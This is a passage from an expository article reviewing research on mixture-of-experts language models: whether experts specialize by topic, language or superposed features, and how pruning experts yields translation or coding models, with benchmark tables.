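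One failed label, for expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE, was about completing common abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the expert's 20 snippets. In other snippets, the expert helped complete "Answers", "jungle", file paths and web addresses. On new snippets, the label had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.3, because it described only one of the things the expert did.

### Bruises, diodes and brand names

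Lasy and colleagues think that most experts are like this. Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so every expert has to handle several. An expert that handles anatomy, diseases and surgery is a medical expert, but one that handles injuries, electronic components and brand names has no single subject. They call the second possibility the superposed specialization hypothesis, after superposition in neurons.

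To test it, they needed a list of the small features that the model itself distinguishes. They got one from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a token's vector x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

u = TopK(A(x − c) + d), and then x̂ = Bu + c

A and B are learned matrices, and c and d are learned offsets. TopK keeps the largest entries of its input and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Each entry of u is a feature, and people can often say what it responds to, such as words for bruises. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features. Depending on the version, 64 or 128 of them are active on a typical token.

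The next step was to find the features that make the router choose a given expert. Expert i is chosen when its score zᵢ exceeds the k-th highest score among the other experts, here called τᵢ. The margin is therefore

mᵢ = zᵢ − τᵢ

For each active feature, the team estimated how much removing it would shrink the margin. They favored features that support an expert more on the tokens it receives than on other tokens, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

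They took the top 20 features of every expert, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single narrow topic, all 20 features would fall into one cluster. If the features were a random assortment, each cluster would have a chance of (49/50)²⁰ of receiving none of them, so the expected number of clusters would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

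The actual average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. By this count, experts are closer to a random assortment than to a single topic, though somewhat more coherent than chance.

Both reference points deserve some caution. With fifty clusters, each topic is narrow, so a broad subject can cover several clusters. An expert with features for Python imports, web page tags and error messages might occupy three clusters and still be a coding expert. The figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If some are much larger than others, a random set of features would occupy fewer clusters, and the experts would be closer to chance than they seem.

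The individual examples are harder to dismiss. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which the team picked at random, responds to words for injuries, such as "bruised", to diodes and resistors, to the last parts of brand names, and to punctuation in code, formulas and legal citations. Another expert responds both to instructions for the C compiler and to herbs and spices.

Token identity doesn't account for most of this routing. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a lookup table based on the current token predicted the experts with an F1 of 0.37. A classifier that used the single most active feature reached 0.28, and one that used 128 features reached 0.79. The router therefore seems to combine many signals on each token. In layer 11 of OLMoE, token identity predicted the experts better, with a score of 0.56, but features still scored higher, at 0.74.

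*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) counts how many experts dominate each of about a million features per layer. In every layer, more than half of the features have exactly one dominant expert. Experts can still be mixed, because there are so many more features than experts. In a layer with 256 experts, half a million such features would average about 2,000 per expert.

### Can a single sentence describe an expert?

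The first two accounts conflict most clearly over labels. When Lasy and colleagues applied the labeling method of Herbst and colleagues to gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, the labels scored on average 0.38 and 0.31. In the original test, most experts had scored above 0.8. On OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. Longer descriptions built from 45 features per expert scored 0.49 and 0.60.

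Lasy and colleagues point out that the original test was easier. Half of its snippets were positive, so a judge who always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. In the new test only 15 of 100 snippets were positive, so the same judge would have an F1 of 0.26. The new instructions also required the judge to reject snippets that merely shared a word with the label.

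The two studies differ more deeply in how they chose snippets. Herbst and colleagues took both the examples for the label and the positive test snippets from text where an expert contributed most. Lasy and colleagues tested the labels on any text containing tokens that the router had sent to the expert. Both results could be right if an expert has one characteristic function, where it contributes most, and many smaller ones elsewhere. Deleting the expert removes all of these functions, so anyone who wants to delete it has to consider them all.

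### Why would training mix unrelated features?

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons, the first of which is interference. Bruises and diodes rarely appear in the same passage, so an expert can use the same neurons for both without confusing them. Anatomy and diseases often appear together, so storing them in the same neurons would cause errors. Training should therefore push related features into different experts and let unrelated ones share an expert.

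This argument is theoretical, and the cluster count doesn't fit it particularly well. If interference were the main force, an expert's 20 features should be more varied than a random assortment and occupy more than 16.6 clusters. They occupy about 11, which suggests that something also groups related features. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's geometric account may explain this, since tokens with similar vectors receive similar router scores. A more direct test would be to check whether features that share an expert occur together less often than other features do.

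The other reason is load balancing over small batches. The penalty is L = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ. Suppose there are four experts, and a confident router sends code evenly to A and B and prose evenly to C and D. If a batch is half code and half prose, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens and the penalty is 1, the value for perfectly even use. If the same tokens arrive as one batch of code and one of prose, A and B each receive half the code batch while C and D receive none, so the penalty is 4 × 2 × (½ × ½) = 2. The prose batch gives the same result. The router divides the tokens identically in both cases, but the penalty is higher when each batch contains a single subject.

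Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's developers trained it with batches of four million tokens, which should contain a wide range of subjects, yet its experts are about as mixed as those of gpt-oss-20b. This is not necessarily a counterexample, because developers can apply the penalty to smaller pieces of a batch, called micro-batches, and then the size of the full batch matters much less.

In *Demons in the Detail* (2025), Qiu and colleagues compared balancing the load among experts over the whole batch with balancing it over micro-batches. With whole-batch balancing, experts specialized more and in interpretable ways, and the model performed better, but training was slightly slower.

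Load balancing can't fully explain why bruises and diodes go to the same expert. The penalty discourages reserving experts for a subject, but a layer could keep the penalty low on a batch of pure code by giving each expert a narrow operation that every subject needs, such as completing word endings.

### Domains as sets of neurons

Zhou and colleagues asked whether subjects might be easier to tell apart inside experts than between them. They scored each neuron on a sample of text by

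I = ‖w‖ √(Σ (g a)²)

The sum runs over the tokens in the sample. For each token, g is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, or zero if the router doesn't choose that expert, and a is the neuron's activation. The vector w is the column of the expert's output matrix that the activation multiplies. A neuron scores high if the router often chooses its expert and the neuron then adds a lot to the output.

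The team computed these scores in six models, using nine kinds of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as both free text and multiple-choice questions, plus code as free text. For each kind, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two separate samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model. Samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, and random sets of neurons would share about 6%.

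Some of this must come from routing, because a neuron can't score on tokens that never reach its expert. To see how much, the team compared the overlaps with what the experts alone would produce. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two samples of the same kind of text shared 66% of their top neurons, compared with 38% if each expert had contributed the same number of neurons at random. Samples of different kinds shared 16%, compared with up to 29% if every expert had ranked its neurons in the same order for all kinds of text. Two subjects that use the same expert therefore rely partly on different neurons within it.

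The choice of words doesn't explain the pattern either, because the same token engages different neurons in a program and in a medical text. When the team repeated the comparison with only the six to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample, 74% to 91% of the gap between same-kind and different-kind overlap remained.

How often the router uses an expert accounts for a good part of the gap. When the team scored neurons by their contribution per token received, the gap in Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 50 percentage points to 28. This score leaves out that a subject may use some experts much more than others, so it probably understates the division between subjects.

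Zhou and colleagues also followed OLMoE through its training. The neurons for different kinds of text were already distinct after 20 billion of the run's roughly five trillion tokens. The ranking of individual neurons kept changing after that, and the rank correlation between the run's first and last checkpoints was only 0.34. The later stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and preferences, changed the ranking little. A model can therefore stay divided into domains while the neurons that make up each domain change.

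### The same subject in a different format

The top neurons depend heavily on format as well as subject. Free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared 35% of their top neurons on average, while two samples with the same subject and format shared 61% for free text and 67% for multiple choice. This suggests that comparisons based only on exam questions, such as the one behind the standing committee, partly measure what exams have in common. Within each format, samples on the same subject still overlapped by at least 40 percentage points more than samples on different subjects.

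The deletion experiments described earlier, which wiped out coding in all six models, also show that format affects performance. The table gives Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's scores, in percent, on other subjects, again with the top 10% of neurons for one kind of text deleted.

| Test | Intact model | Without top free-text neurons for the subject | Without top multiple-choice neurons for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
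| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 97 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese exams (CMMLU) | 85 | 76 | 47 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 84 | 78 | 71 |
| Medical research questions (PubMedQA) | 76 | 63 | 38 |

Mathematics scores collapsed whichever set of neurons the team removed. On the Chinese exams, the model did fairly well without the neurons most important for Chinese prose but much worse without those most important for Chinese exam questions. Some of the exam-question neurons may help with exam questions in any language, but tests on the matching subject alone can't show whether they do.

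Code and mathematics may also be unusually fragile. When the team removed a random quarter of the neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B, scores on two programming tests and a set of competition problems fell below 1%, while multiple-choice scores fell much less. One wrong token can ruin a program or a long calculation, so scores on these tests can drop to zero even when the damage isn't specific to code or mathematics. Removing a random tenth did far less harm, so the targeted deletions are still informative.

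Test scores can also mislead in the other direction. In the older Qwen1.5 model, removing the neurons for medical exam questions raised the PubMedQA score from 15% to 46%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the altered model mostly answered "yes" or "no", which happened to be right more often.

### How a domain can prefer experts without owning them

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a tenth of a layer's experts hold about two-thirds of the top neurons for a subject. This alone doesn't show that subjects have their own experts, because the same heavily used experts might hold the top neurons for every subject.

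To find out, Zhou and colleagues looked only at neurons that made the top set for exactly one kind of text. These were 28% to 40% of each set on average. For every expert and kind of text they computed

enrichment = (the kind's share of the expert's exclusive neurons) / (its share of the layer's exclusive neurons)

If 10% of the exclusive neurons in a layer are for code, but 30% of those in one expert are, that expert's enrichment for code is 3. The experts with significantly more than their share of the exclusive neurons for a given kind of text made up 13% to 23% of a layer's experts and held 66% to 83% of those neurons.

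The team then checked how the router used these experts on new text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts enriched for a kind of text made up 16% of a layer on average. They received 40% of the router's selections on that text and 14% on the other kinds. This is a strong preference, but other experts still received 60% of the selections on that text, and the enriched experts' share on the other kinds was close to the 16% expected if the router chose experts evenly. The preference was much weaker in Qwen1.5, where the enriched experts received 27% of the selections on their kind of text and 23% on the other kinds.

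This is compatible with the other two accounts. An expert may close brackets in LaTeX, and the router will then send it more mathematics than average because mathematical papers contain so much LaTeX. Or it may serve a dozen unrelated features, two of which are common in code, and the router will then send it more code than average. Neither expert contains the subject, which also depends on many experts that process it no more often than other text.

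Neurons divide the work more finely than experts do, which is why Zhou and colleagues also use neuron scores for pruning. But most neurons aren't specific to one subject either. Only 10% to 24% of neurons scored at least twice as high on one kind of text as on any other. A neuron that detects open brackets, for example, could pass Herbst and colleagues' single-concept test and still be important for both code and mathematics.

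The overlaps give a rough idea of how much deleting one subject's neurons would damage other subjects. Different kinds of text shared 15% to 24% of their top neurons when each set contained 6.25% of a layer's neurons, and 22% to 31% when each contained 12.5%. Deleting the top 10% for code should therefore remove between 15% and 31% of the top 10% for another kind of text. A random deletion of the same size would remove 10%.

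## Are human languages easier to isolate than other capabilities?

"Language capability" can mean command of a particular language, such as Hebrew. It can also mean the grammar and fluency that a model needs for any task, including following an instruction, writing a coherent sentence and stopping when the answer is complete.

General fluency is a poor candidate for removal because a model that can't read a question or finish a sentence will also fail tests of coding, law and arithmetic. No set of experts for fluency could therefore be separated from those other capabilities. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) found, for example, that one expert in an early layer of Mixtral-8x7B was important for arithmetic, for naming the language of a sentence and for recalling capital cities. Deleting it lowered average accuracy on these tasks by 16% from 87.8%, while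 deleting the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

Command of one human language is a better candidate for isolation than a capability such as coding. Hebrew and English text consist largely of different tokens, and routing to experts depends partly on the token. A passage also tends to stay in one language, whereas a program mixes code with English words and numbers.

### How many experts prefer Hebrew?

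*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* compares routing on 1,300 pairs of Hebrew and English passages. For each expert, the researchers computed a Language Specificity Index from h, its average routing probability on Hebrew tokens, and e, its average on English tokens:

LSI = (h − e) / (h + e)

The index runs from −1 for an expert used only for English to +1 for one used only for Hebrew. The researchers labeled experts above 0.1 as Hebrew-specialized, those below −0.1 as English-specialized and the rest as shared. They applied this method to two models with 128 routed experts per layer, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, before and after further training on a mix of 60% Hebrew and 40% English.

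| Model | Hebrew | English | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base model | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen, after further training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, base model | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after further training | 0 | 1 | 127 |

By this count, 56.2% of the experts in the Qwen base model count as specialized in one language, compared with about a quarter in Nemotron. But the threshold is low. An index of 0.1 means that h is 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times e, so an expert is labeled Hebrew-specialized if the router uses it about 22% more on Hebrew than on English.

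The counts also can't be used to choose experts to delete, because the researchers averaged the index across layers for each expert number. Expert numbers don't correspond from one layer to the next, so the average combines unrelated experts. Strong preferences in single layers may cancel out, so the true number of specialists could be higher than the table shows.

Further training reduced the number of experts that prefer Hebrew in both models and left most experts shared between languages. Average scores on Hebrew tests still rose slightly, from 61.9 to 62.7 for Qwen and from 65.6 to 68.0 for Nemotron, so the number of experts that prefer a language is a poor guide to how well the model knows it. This evidence concerns only routing preferences, the weakest of the three claims, because the researchers did not delete any experts.

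### Languages diverge at both ends of the model

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared, layer by layer, how models route the same passages in English and 12 other languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts used for a translation differed most from those used for the English original in the first and last layers, and least in the middle. Two other models showed roughly the same pattern. In OLMoE, a model trained almost entirely on English, only a few languages showed it.

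The middle layers seem to do work that doesn't depend on the language of the text. The more closely a language's routing in these layers matched English routing, the better the model understood that language. The correlation was strong in OLMoE and moderate in gpt-oss-20b. Bambara, a West African language that the models barely understand, was routed very differently from English at every depth.

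Subjects showed the opposite pattern, with the routing of medical and mathematical text differing most from that of general text in the middle layers. These differences were smaller than those between languages, which is the most direct evidence that routers separate languages more sharply than subjects. The comparison may even overstate the effect of subject, because the medical and mathematical texts were formatted as instructions while the general text was ordinary prose.

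Vocabulary may be one reason for the sharper separation. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) trained OLMoE on another 35 billion tokens, spread evenly over seven languages. Routing for the different languages diverged as expected, but mainly in the last layers. In the final layer, languages that shared more tokens had more similar routing, with a rank correlation of 0.56 in magnitude. Belonging to the same language family mattered much less (0.11). Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and had similar routing, while English and Dutch, which are related but share only about 9%, did not.

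Khandelwal's team also tried to teach the model related languages by training only a few experts in the last two layers. This worked better when they included five widely shared experts per layer than when they trained only the language-specific ones. Command of a language therefore seems to depend partly on experts that other languages also use, even in the layers where languages are most separate.

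### Exclusive and shared experts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, used a stricter definition of a language expert. They ran reading-comprehension questions in ten languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B and took the 15 experts in each layer that the router chose most often for each language. For each of these experts they computed

W = p(language) / (sum of p over all ten languages)

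where p is the fraction of a language's tokens for which the router chooses the expert. An expert is exclusive to a language if W is above 0.4, and shared if no language reaches more than that. With ten languages, an expert that serves all of them equally has W = 0.1 for each. At W = 0.4, the other nine languages average 0.067 each, so the router chooses the expert six times as often for its main language as for a typical other one.

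Exclusive experts were fairly common in early layers, rare in the middle and common again near the end. Languages such as French and German, which have plenty of training text but far less than English, had few exclusive experts. The paper's main text says that English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the most, but its appendix contradicts this and names the two low-resource languages, Swahili and Bengali.

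If the middle layers hold skills that all languages can use, steering another language towards the experts English uses there might improve its results. Chen and colleagues tested this in layers 10 to 39. They raised the router's score z for each shared expert according to how strongly the expert was associated with English:

new score = z + λ W |z|

Average accuracy on mathematics problems in six languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7%. Swahili gained 7.2 points, while Japanese and German gained nothing. Steering towards Chinese instead raised the average by 0.7 points. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because the team reported results for the best value of λ, which sets the strength of the push. Still, steering in the early or late layers made results worse, and Bandarkar and colleagues also obtained small gains from steering only in the middle layers. Mathematics questions in Swahili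 therefore seem to depend on experts that English also uses, which would make it hard to remove mathematics in just one language.

### Finding experts by removing them

Dixit and colleagues went beyond analyzing routing and measured how Mixtral's performance changed when they removed experts. Removing one expert at a time can mislead if another can take over. If experts A and B can each do the same job alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, even though removing both would severely hurt performance.

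The researchers therefore estimated Shapley values, which come from game theory. Imagine adding the experts to an empty model one by one in a random order. If S is the set already present when expert i arrives, and v is the model's accuracy, then

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

In the example, A adds 1 when it arrives before B and 0 when it arrives after, so each expert gets a value of ½.

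They did this for all 256 experts in Mixtral, with three kinds of task: adding, subtracting and multiplying large numbers, identifying which of five languages a sentence was in, and naming the capitals of 20 countries. In the first six layers, mostly the same experts mattered for every task. In the later layers, similar tasks still relied on similar experts, but the three kinds of task relied on different ones.

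The study found experts for telling languages apart, which the abstract describes as language-specific experts. This provides little evidence about whether a model's command of French is separate from its command of German, because recognizing that a sentence is French is much easier than writing French. Even for recognition, the later experts that mattered for French were largely the same ones that mattered for German or Italian.

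For arithmetic, the team also deleted experts from the top or bottom of the ranking. Deleting the 70 least important experts lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14%, from about 65%. Deleting a single top expert lowered it by about as much, and deleting the top 40 reduced it to zero. The model needs those 40 experts for mathematics, but the team didn't report whether it could still name languages or capitals without them. Since an early expert was important for every task, many of the 40 may be general-purpose.

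### Facts that several languages share

A model may answer a question correctly in English but not in Bengali. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used such inconsistencies to find the experts that help a model recall a fact. They asked Qwen3-30B-A3B and the larger GLM-4.5-Air hundreds of obscure questions, such as which species first made stone tools, in 12 to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts with higher routing weights in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed.

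To avoid picking experts for a language or for answering questions in general, the researchers left out the first and last few layers and the experts that ranked near the top for many questions. They also subtracted each expert's average weight in each language. This left at most 25 of about 6,000 experts per question. They then switched those experts off and asked the question again.

| Experts switched off | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
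|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| A random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions correctly in any language. This supports the view that the model uses the same experts to recall a fact in different languages. If so, deleting the experts specific to French should leave the model able to recall most facts in other languages.

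In the second row of the table, switching off the experts for one question did little harm to others. This may be weak evidence that individual facts are separable, because an expert chosen for a question about stone tools may hardly be active on a question about a football club. Switching it off would then have little effect on the football question, whatever the expert contains. A stricter test would switch off experts that are as active on a question as the selected ones, but that the method did not select.

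The method also works only for facts that the model recalls in some languages but not others. When the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, switching off the selected experts had much less effect, perhaps because the model had other ways to reach the answer. Making the router choose the selected experts more often didn't help the model answer correctly. The team concludes that the experts are necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer.

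### A model that only translates

Translation is a natural test of whether a subset of experts is enough for a task, because it requires at least two languages but relatively little knowledge or reasoning. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) tried to keep only the experts that gpt-oss-20b needs for translation.

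They ran translations between English and four other languages (German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic) through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing weight, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. They kept more experts in layers where the routing for another language differed most from the routing for English. They then briefly fine-tuned the most heavily pruned models on 10,000 translations written by the original model. The table shows translation quality from 0 to 1, averaged over both directions between English and five widely used languages.

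| Experts deleted | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.942 | – |
| 50% | 0.930 | – |
| 69% | 0.859 | 0.904 |
| 75% | – | 0.902 |
| 87.5% | – | 0.871 |

Half the experts are therefore a sufficient subset for translation, with almost no loss of quality. The abstract says that fine-tuning recovers the original performance with 75% of experts deleted, but this somewhat overstates the result, since the score fell from 0.942 to 0.902. Recovery was also weaker for Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. Still, the model with 75% deleted has 6.6 billion parameters instead of 20.9 billion and scores only slightly below NLLB-200, a model built specifically for translation.

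Before fine-tuning, heavily pruned models often failed by producing malformed output, repeating themselves endlessly or never giving a final answer. When they did finish, their translations could still be good. Pruning often damaged the general fluency that every task needs before it destroyed the ability to translate.

The remaining experts were not specific to the four calibration languages. Quality in Russian, Spanish and Mandarin held up about as well, even though the calibration text included none of them. At 75% deletion, the sets kept for different languages had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6. For sets of eight experts out of 32, that means about six are shared, compared with two expected by chance. Leaving a language out of the calibration text is therefore not a reliable way to remove it from the model, at least if the model knows the language well.

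Martin and colleagues also tried deleting the highest-ranked experts first. Translation collapsed sooner than when they deleted experts at random, so the model depends heavily on the experts their method keeps. Their results show that these experts are enough for translation, but they tested no other capability, so we don't know whether other capabilities depend on the same experts.

### Has anyone deleted one language and spared the rest?

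Chen and colleagues came closest, by preventing the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B from choosing the experts exclusive to one language, which has the same effect as deleting them. They blocked experts in five layers at a time, at the start, middle or end of the model, so each test blocked about 75 experts at most. The table shows percentage accuracy on mathematics problems in several languages after they blocked experts in the first five layers.

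| Experts blocked | Swahili | Bengali | Japanese | Chinese | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 84.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Swahili-exclusive | 6.8 | 72.8 | 83.6 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 94.4 |
| Bengali-exclusive | 34.4 | 53.6 | 84.8 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 94.4 |

Without the Swahili experts, the model could solve almost no problems in Swahili but did about as well as before in most other languages. The exception was Bengali, where its score fell by 12 points. Blocking the Bengali experts lowered its Swahili score by 20 points. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, so shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain this. Some of these experts may be used for any language the model has learned poorly.

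Better-known languages were much harder to remove in this way. Blocking their exclusive experts in the first five layers lowered accuracy by less than six points in Chinese and by less than four in German, Japanese, Spanish, French and English. Blocking experts in the middle layers had little effect on any language except Swahili, where accuracy fell by 6.8 points.

Blocking a language's experts in the last five layers affected the language of the model's answers more than their correctness. With its French experts blocked, the model still understood French and solved French problems about as well as before, but the share of its answers that were consistently in French fell from 88% to 4%. For German, the share fell from 86% to 12%. Blocking one language's experts hardly changed how consistently the model answered in the others. Blocking the experts exclusive to English had no effect on English.

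These results are the best evidence so far that part of a language capability can be isolated in a subset of experts. They cover writing in French or German and understanding Swahili, but not complete command of any of these languages. The team tested the altered models on mathematics, reading comprehension and translation, but did not check whether a model without its French experts could still write code or answer medical questions in English. The team also didn't block experts that were used as often but were not exclusive to a language. That comparison would have separated the damage from losing language-specific experts from the damage from losing heavily used ones.

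## Can a coding model be cut out of a general one?

Martin and colleagues deleted half of gpt-oss-20b's experts, and the model still translated well. Jha tried the same approach with programming, for developers who want a coding assistant small enough to run on their own computers. The study also tests whether the experts needed for code specialize in coding or are needed for every task.

### Pruning two models for code

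Jha pruned two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Gemma has 30 layers with 128 experts each, while Qwen has 256 experts per layer. In each layer, both models send every token through eight experts and one additional network that is always active.

The calibration text consisted of 2,047 samples, or about 3.15 million tokens. About 70% of the samples concerned code: programming exercises, dialogues in which a model calls software tools, and records of AI agents working on software. The other 30% were general chat and reasoning.

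Jha used this text to score the experts in several ways, kept the same number of top-ranked experts in every layer, and deleted the rest without retraining the model.

The main tests were HumanEval+, with 164 Python problems, and MBPP+, with 378. The model writes one short program for each problem, and the score is the percentage that pass all the test cases.

Jha also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts existing text. If pₜ is the probability that the model assigns to the t-th token after seeing all the earlier ones, the perplexity on N tokens is

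perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pₜ)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one fifth has a perplexity of 5. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B when Jha chose the experts with REAP, which scores each expert by averaging its routing weight times its output size over the tokens it receives.

| Experts kept | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
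|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0 | 77.2 | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75% | 89.0 | 75.9 | 5.42 | 5.80 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 72.8 | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 37.5% | 86.0 | 73.3 | 5.89 | 30.99 |
| 25% | 78.7 | 65.9 | 5.45 | 30.92 |

With half the experts deleted, the model solved one more HumanEval+ problem than before, a difference well within the noise, but its MBPP+ score fell by 4.5 points, more than chance would explain. With the best half that Jha found, Gemma scored 3.7 points lower on HumanEval+ and 0.8 lower on MBPP+, and neither loss was statistically significant. So half the experts are enough, or very nearly enough, for writing short Python programs.

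Other experiments gave similar results. *OMP-MoE* (2026) describes a different pruning method. With code as calibration text, it deleted half the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model's score on HumanEval, the original version of the test, fell only from 93.3% to 89.6%.

Lasby and colleagues tested much larger models on SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real bugs in existing software. Deleting half the experts lowered Qwen3-Coder-480B's score from 54.0% to 52.2% and raised Kimi-K2's from 55.4% to 57.6%. So the result extends beyond short exercises, although both models' scores fell more on general multiple-choice tests.

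### How much general ability did the model lose?

When Jha deleted half of the Qwen model's experts, perplexity on general chat rose from 5.2 to 12.0, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token fell from 19% to 8%. Perplexity on code hardly changed. Jha concludes that almost all the damage was to abilities other than coding.

But Jha's own results show that perplexity can be badly misleading. Deleting a random half of the Qwen model's experts improved its perplexity on code from 5.38 to 4.82, yet the pruned model solved only 31.1% of HumanEval+. During a perplexity measurement, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so its errors can't build up. When it writes a program, every error becomes part of the text it has to continue, and the pruned model often ended up repeating itself.

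Formatting also affects perplexity. Adding Gemma's usual chat formatting to the test text raised the intact model's perplexity from 12.2 to 170.8, although the same model solves 92.7% of HumanEval+. Deleting a quarter of Gemma's experts even lowered its perplexity on general chat, from 26.3 to 18.5.

Perplexity is also Jha's only measure of what the coding models lost outside coding. The rise to 12.0 probably reflects real damage, but we can't tell from it whether the model can still answer a medical question or solve an equation.

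A good part of the damage could be reversed without restoring the deleted experts. Jha took the Qwen model with only a quarter of its experts and trained it on the intact model's answers to the calibration prompts. The training changed the router, attention and the shared experts, but left the routed experts unchanged. HumanEval+ rose from 78.7% to 84.1%, and perplexity on general chat fell from 30.9 to 9.4.

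### Why keeping the most code-specific experts fails

If coding were isolated in specialists, the best coding model would consist of the experts that contribute far more to code than to other text. To test this, Jha first measured each expert's average contribution per token of a text D:

F(D) = (1/|D|) Σ g ‖f‖

Here |D| is the number of tokens in the text, and the sum adds up routing weight times output size over the tokens that the expert receives. The code-specific score is the ratio

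S = F(coding text) / (F(general text) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The coding text is the full calibration mix, including its general samples. That doesn't affect the ranking, because it scales every ratio by the same factor and adds the same constant.

Suppose expert A contributes 10 units per token on both coding and general text, while expert B contributes 0.1 on coding text and 0.01 on general text. The ratio of coding to general contribution is 1 for A and 10 for B, so B scores higher even though A contributes 100 times as much on coding text.

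The table shows HumanEval+ scores after Jha deleted half the experts of each model according to different scores.

| Experts kept | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| Highest REAP score | 89.6 | 76.2 |
| Highest total routing weight | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Largest average output | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Most specific to code | 20.1 | 64.0 |
| Random half | 31.1 | 9.1 |

In the Qwen model, keeping the most code-specific half of the experts worked worse than keeping a random half. According to Jha, selecting experts by the ratio discards large generalists like A, which handle syntax, formatting and other work needed for all text.

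Super experts, such as the one whose deletion made DeepSeek-V2-Lite collapse, are one example of this general machinery. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model has nearly the same super experts whether it processes English articles, Chinese exams, mathematics or code. Deleting them made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason. Ranking experts by how specific they are to one domain does not account for this importance across all domains.

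Jha also tried a compromise between contribution and specificity:

S = F(coding text)² / (F(coding text) + F(general text))

Under this score, A gets 5 and B gets about 0.09, so specificity matters mainly between experts of similar size. With a quarter of the experts left, the Qwen model solved 47.0% of HumanEval+ problems, compared with 78.7% under REAP. Jha sees this as evidence that the model gets worse as specificity gets more weight.

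That comparison doesn't fully isolate specificity, because the compromise also rewards experts for being used often, which REAP does not. Total routing weight rewards frequent use too, and it made the Qwen model collapse at this size, so some of the 32-point gap may not be due to specificity. The result with half the experts is more convincing, because total routing weight did well there and specificity still failed.

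The failure was also milder in Gemma, where the code-specific half of the experts solved far more problems than a random half and slightly more than the experts with the largest average outputs. On MBPP+ it slightly outperformed REAP, 53.4% to 51.1%. Choosing experts by specificity still worked clearly worse than using the best score on both models, so contribution is the better guide, but only when measured in a way that suits the model.

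In another experiment, Jha kept the experts most active on general text and chose the rest using REAP-style scores. With a quarter of the experts left, the Qwen model's HumanEval+ score rose from 78.7% to 82.9%. The gain is only seven problems, but it suggests that protecting general experts can improve a coding model.

### Is there one set of coding experts?

REAP was the best score for Qwen, and total routing weight was the best for Gemma. On Gemma, REAP did 12.8 points worse than total routing weight, and the model pruned with REAP solved no HumanEval+ problems when a quarter of its experts were left. Jha does not explain the difference, because the two models differ in several ways, but advises developers to test several scores on every new model.

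The experts kept under the two scores also differed considerably. In the Qwen model, the two halves shared roughly 60% of their experts, and either half could code almost as well as the intact model. In Gemma, they shared 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Either the experts kept under both scores provide most of the coding ability, or different experts can substitute for each other. In the second case, no single set could be called the model's coding experts.

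All these scores are indirect, so Jha also tried to measure each expert's effect on the Qwen model. In each of 2,000 trials, Jha switched off a random half of the experts and ran some text through the model, then ran the same text with only the other half switched off. An expert's importance is how much higher the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) was, on average, in the run without that expert than in the run with it.

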